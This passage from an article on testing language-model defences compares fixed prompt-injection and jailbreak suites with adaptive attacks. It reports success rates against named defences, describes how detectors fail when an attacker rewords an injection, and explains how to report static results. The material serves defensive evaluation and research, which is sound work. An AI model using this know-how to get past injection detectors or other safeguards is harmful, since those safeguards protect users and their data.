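The contrast with fixed attacks is sharpest on the agent benchmark AgentDojo, where the built-in attack strings succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against MetaSecAlign.

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. The participants beat every challenge. The researchers compared the methods directly on a subset of scenarios. The static attack succeeded on none of them, the automated search on 69% and the participants on all. The participants' result pools the efforts of hundreds of people, so it doesn't mean that a typical person does better than the automated search.

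These results come from tests with a strong attacker. The automated methods had plenty of computing power and, when attacking a detector, were given its confidence score, which an outsider normally wouldn't see. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether anyone could break the defences, not how hard it would be. They also tested the defences mostly one at a time, although they report that combining detectors did not solve the problem. The rates therefore don't predict how often ordinary attackers would get through a large provider's layered system.

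A good score on a fixed suite reveals little about how a model would perform against a strong attacker. Nasr and colleagues argue that no test can prove a defence robust, and that a serious attempt to break it can at best "fail to prove that the defense is broken". A fixed suite does not meet that standard, because it only tries a handful of old strings.

### A smaller gap in 2026

In June 2026, He, Wang and colleagues made a similar comparison for prompt injection. They protected a small model, Qwen3-4B, with each of seven defences and attacked it with AgentDojo tasks. The table gives the success rates of the best static and best adaptive attacks on each defence.

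| Defence on Qwen3-4B | Best static attack | Best adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2% | 57.5% |
| Spotlighting | 45.7% | 52.5% |
| Data Sentinel | 33.6% | 50.0% |
| PromptGuard | 31.2% | 57.5% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 25.5% | 27.5% |
| MELON | 6.0% | 30.0% |
| PIGuard | 5.7% | 50.0% |
| MetaSecAlign | 4.5% | 25.0% |
| Average of the seven defences | 21.7% | 41.8% |

On a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, the average rose from 12.4% to 23.9%. The ranking of the defences also changed on Qwen3-4B. PIGuard did almost as well as the best defence against static attacks, and far better than Prompt Sandwiching. It did much worse than Prompt Sandwiching against adaptive attacks, which hardly changed Prompt Sandwiching's rate. A developer who chose between these two by their static scores would have picked the one that adaptive attacks broke more often.

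However, the two columns cover different cases. The static results cover 420 cases. To save computing time, He and colleagues ran the adaptive attacks on only 40. They picked these because a simple fixed attack had already worked on them when the model had no defence, so part of the rise may come from easier cases. The rate for the undefended model also rose, by 11 points. Running the static attacks on the same 40 cases would show how much of the gap is due to adaptation.

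He and colleagues think the defences fail because they check whether a text resembles a known injection, and an attacker can change that by rewording the injection. They trained their own defence on more varied attacks and taught it to check whether each action serves the user's request. Against this defence, none of six adaptive attacks succeeded on more than 3 of the 40 cases on either model. This is a better test than a static one, but so far only the defence's developers have run it.

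### The case for fixed suites

The result of an adaptive test depends on the attacker as well as the defence. Against MetaSecAlign, 96% of attacks succeeded in Nasr and colleagues' test and at most 25% in He and colleagues', even though the second study included a similar search attack with settings taken from the first. Differences in the protected models, test cases and budgets may all have contributed to the gap. If a new version of a model did this much better than the last in an adaptive test, it would be unclear whether the model had improved or the attacker had become weaker.

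Adaptive attacks aren't always stronger than a fixed list of attacks. In each of He and colleagues' 40 cases, at least one of six simple fixed attacks had already succeeded on the undefended model. Trying all six would therefore have succeeded every time, while the best adaptive method succeeded in only 23 of the 40 cases for Qwen3-4B.

They also take more queries. Nasr and colleagues describe one gradient-based method that optimises a short string over 500 steps, with 512 queries at each step, for a total of 256,000. A fixed wrapper needs one query per attempt, so a small team can run a fixed suite after every update.

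Repetition also makes results comparable from one release to the next, as in regression testing. Maple and colleagues send the same 264 requests with and without attacks, and the same judges score both sets of replies. They then calculate what they call the resilience gap:

resilience gap = share of safe replies to plain requests − share of safe replies under attack

A small gap is not good in itself, since a model that answers every harmful request has a gap of zero. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many comparisons of attack success rates fail because they compare unlike things or measure safety poorly. A fixed suite helps make comparisons like for like, but it does not correct a poor measure of safety.

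Fixed suites also resemble what many real attackers do, which is to copy a prompt and give up if it fails. Even Nasr and colleagues consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks.

A failed adaptive attack may be almost no evidence that a model is robust. Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026), in *RAISED*, trained models to respond to a page containing an injection as they would to the same page without it. On AgentDojo, this cut the success rate of static attacks on a Gemma model from 39.5% to 1.0%. They then tried a published adaptive method in which an attacker model learns from rewards. In most of their tests, the attacker never earned a reward, so it had nothing to learn from.

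He and colleagues left out the results of their failed optimization runs and limited their claims to static attacks, rather than presenting the failures as a second success for the defence. They wrote that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness". Their caution seems right, because the same method had worked on a quarter of their cases with the undefended Qwen3-4B. When it fails, the defence may be strong or the attack may have had a poor starting point.

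### What a report of static results should state

Dhouib and colleagues' restriction tells readers which kind of attack the claim covers. To interpret a static score, readers also need to know:

- the model version, the date, the settings and whether the provider's filters were active
- the version of the suite, whether its prompts are public and, if known, whether the developer trained or tuned on them
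- the number of requests, wrappers and tries, with the result for plain requests given equally many tries
- the judge, and how often it misses real successes or counts false ones
- how the system performs on harmless work, including harmless requests in the same wrappers

A defence can lower attack success but make the model worse at its tasks, which can change the verdict on the defence. In Dhouib and colleagues' tests on Gemma, the detector PromptGuard 2 cut attack success from 39.5% to 16.1%, but the agent completed 42.9% of its users' tasks under attack, compared with 64.0% when it had no defence. On another model, doubling the length of one kind of defensive training lowered attack success from 4.0% to 0.7%, but the model's score on short programming problems fell from 64.6% to 13.4%.

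A clean result also needs an upper bound, calculated from the number of questions sampled rather than the number of attempts. Suppose a tester draws 200 egg questions at random, puts each into 30 old wrappers and gets no recipe in 6,000 attempts. The formula should use 200, because 30 attempts at one question are not 30 independent tests. Using 6,000 would give a bound of 0.05%, which is too low. Using 200 gives a bound of 1.5% on the share of similar questions that at least one of the 30 wrappers would get answered. If the judge misses one real success in ten, this rises to about 1.7%.

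The result gives no bound for wrappers outside the list, because the tester chose the 30 wrappers rather than drawing them at random. A fair summary is that none of these 30 wrappers produced a recipe for any of the 200 egg questions on the date of the test, with the filters on, and that nobody tried adaptive attacks.
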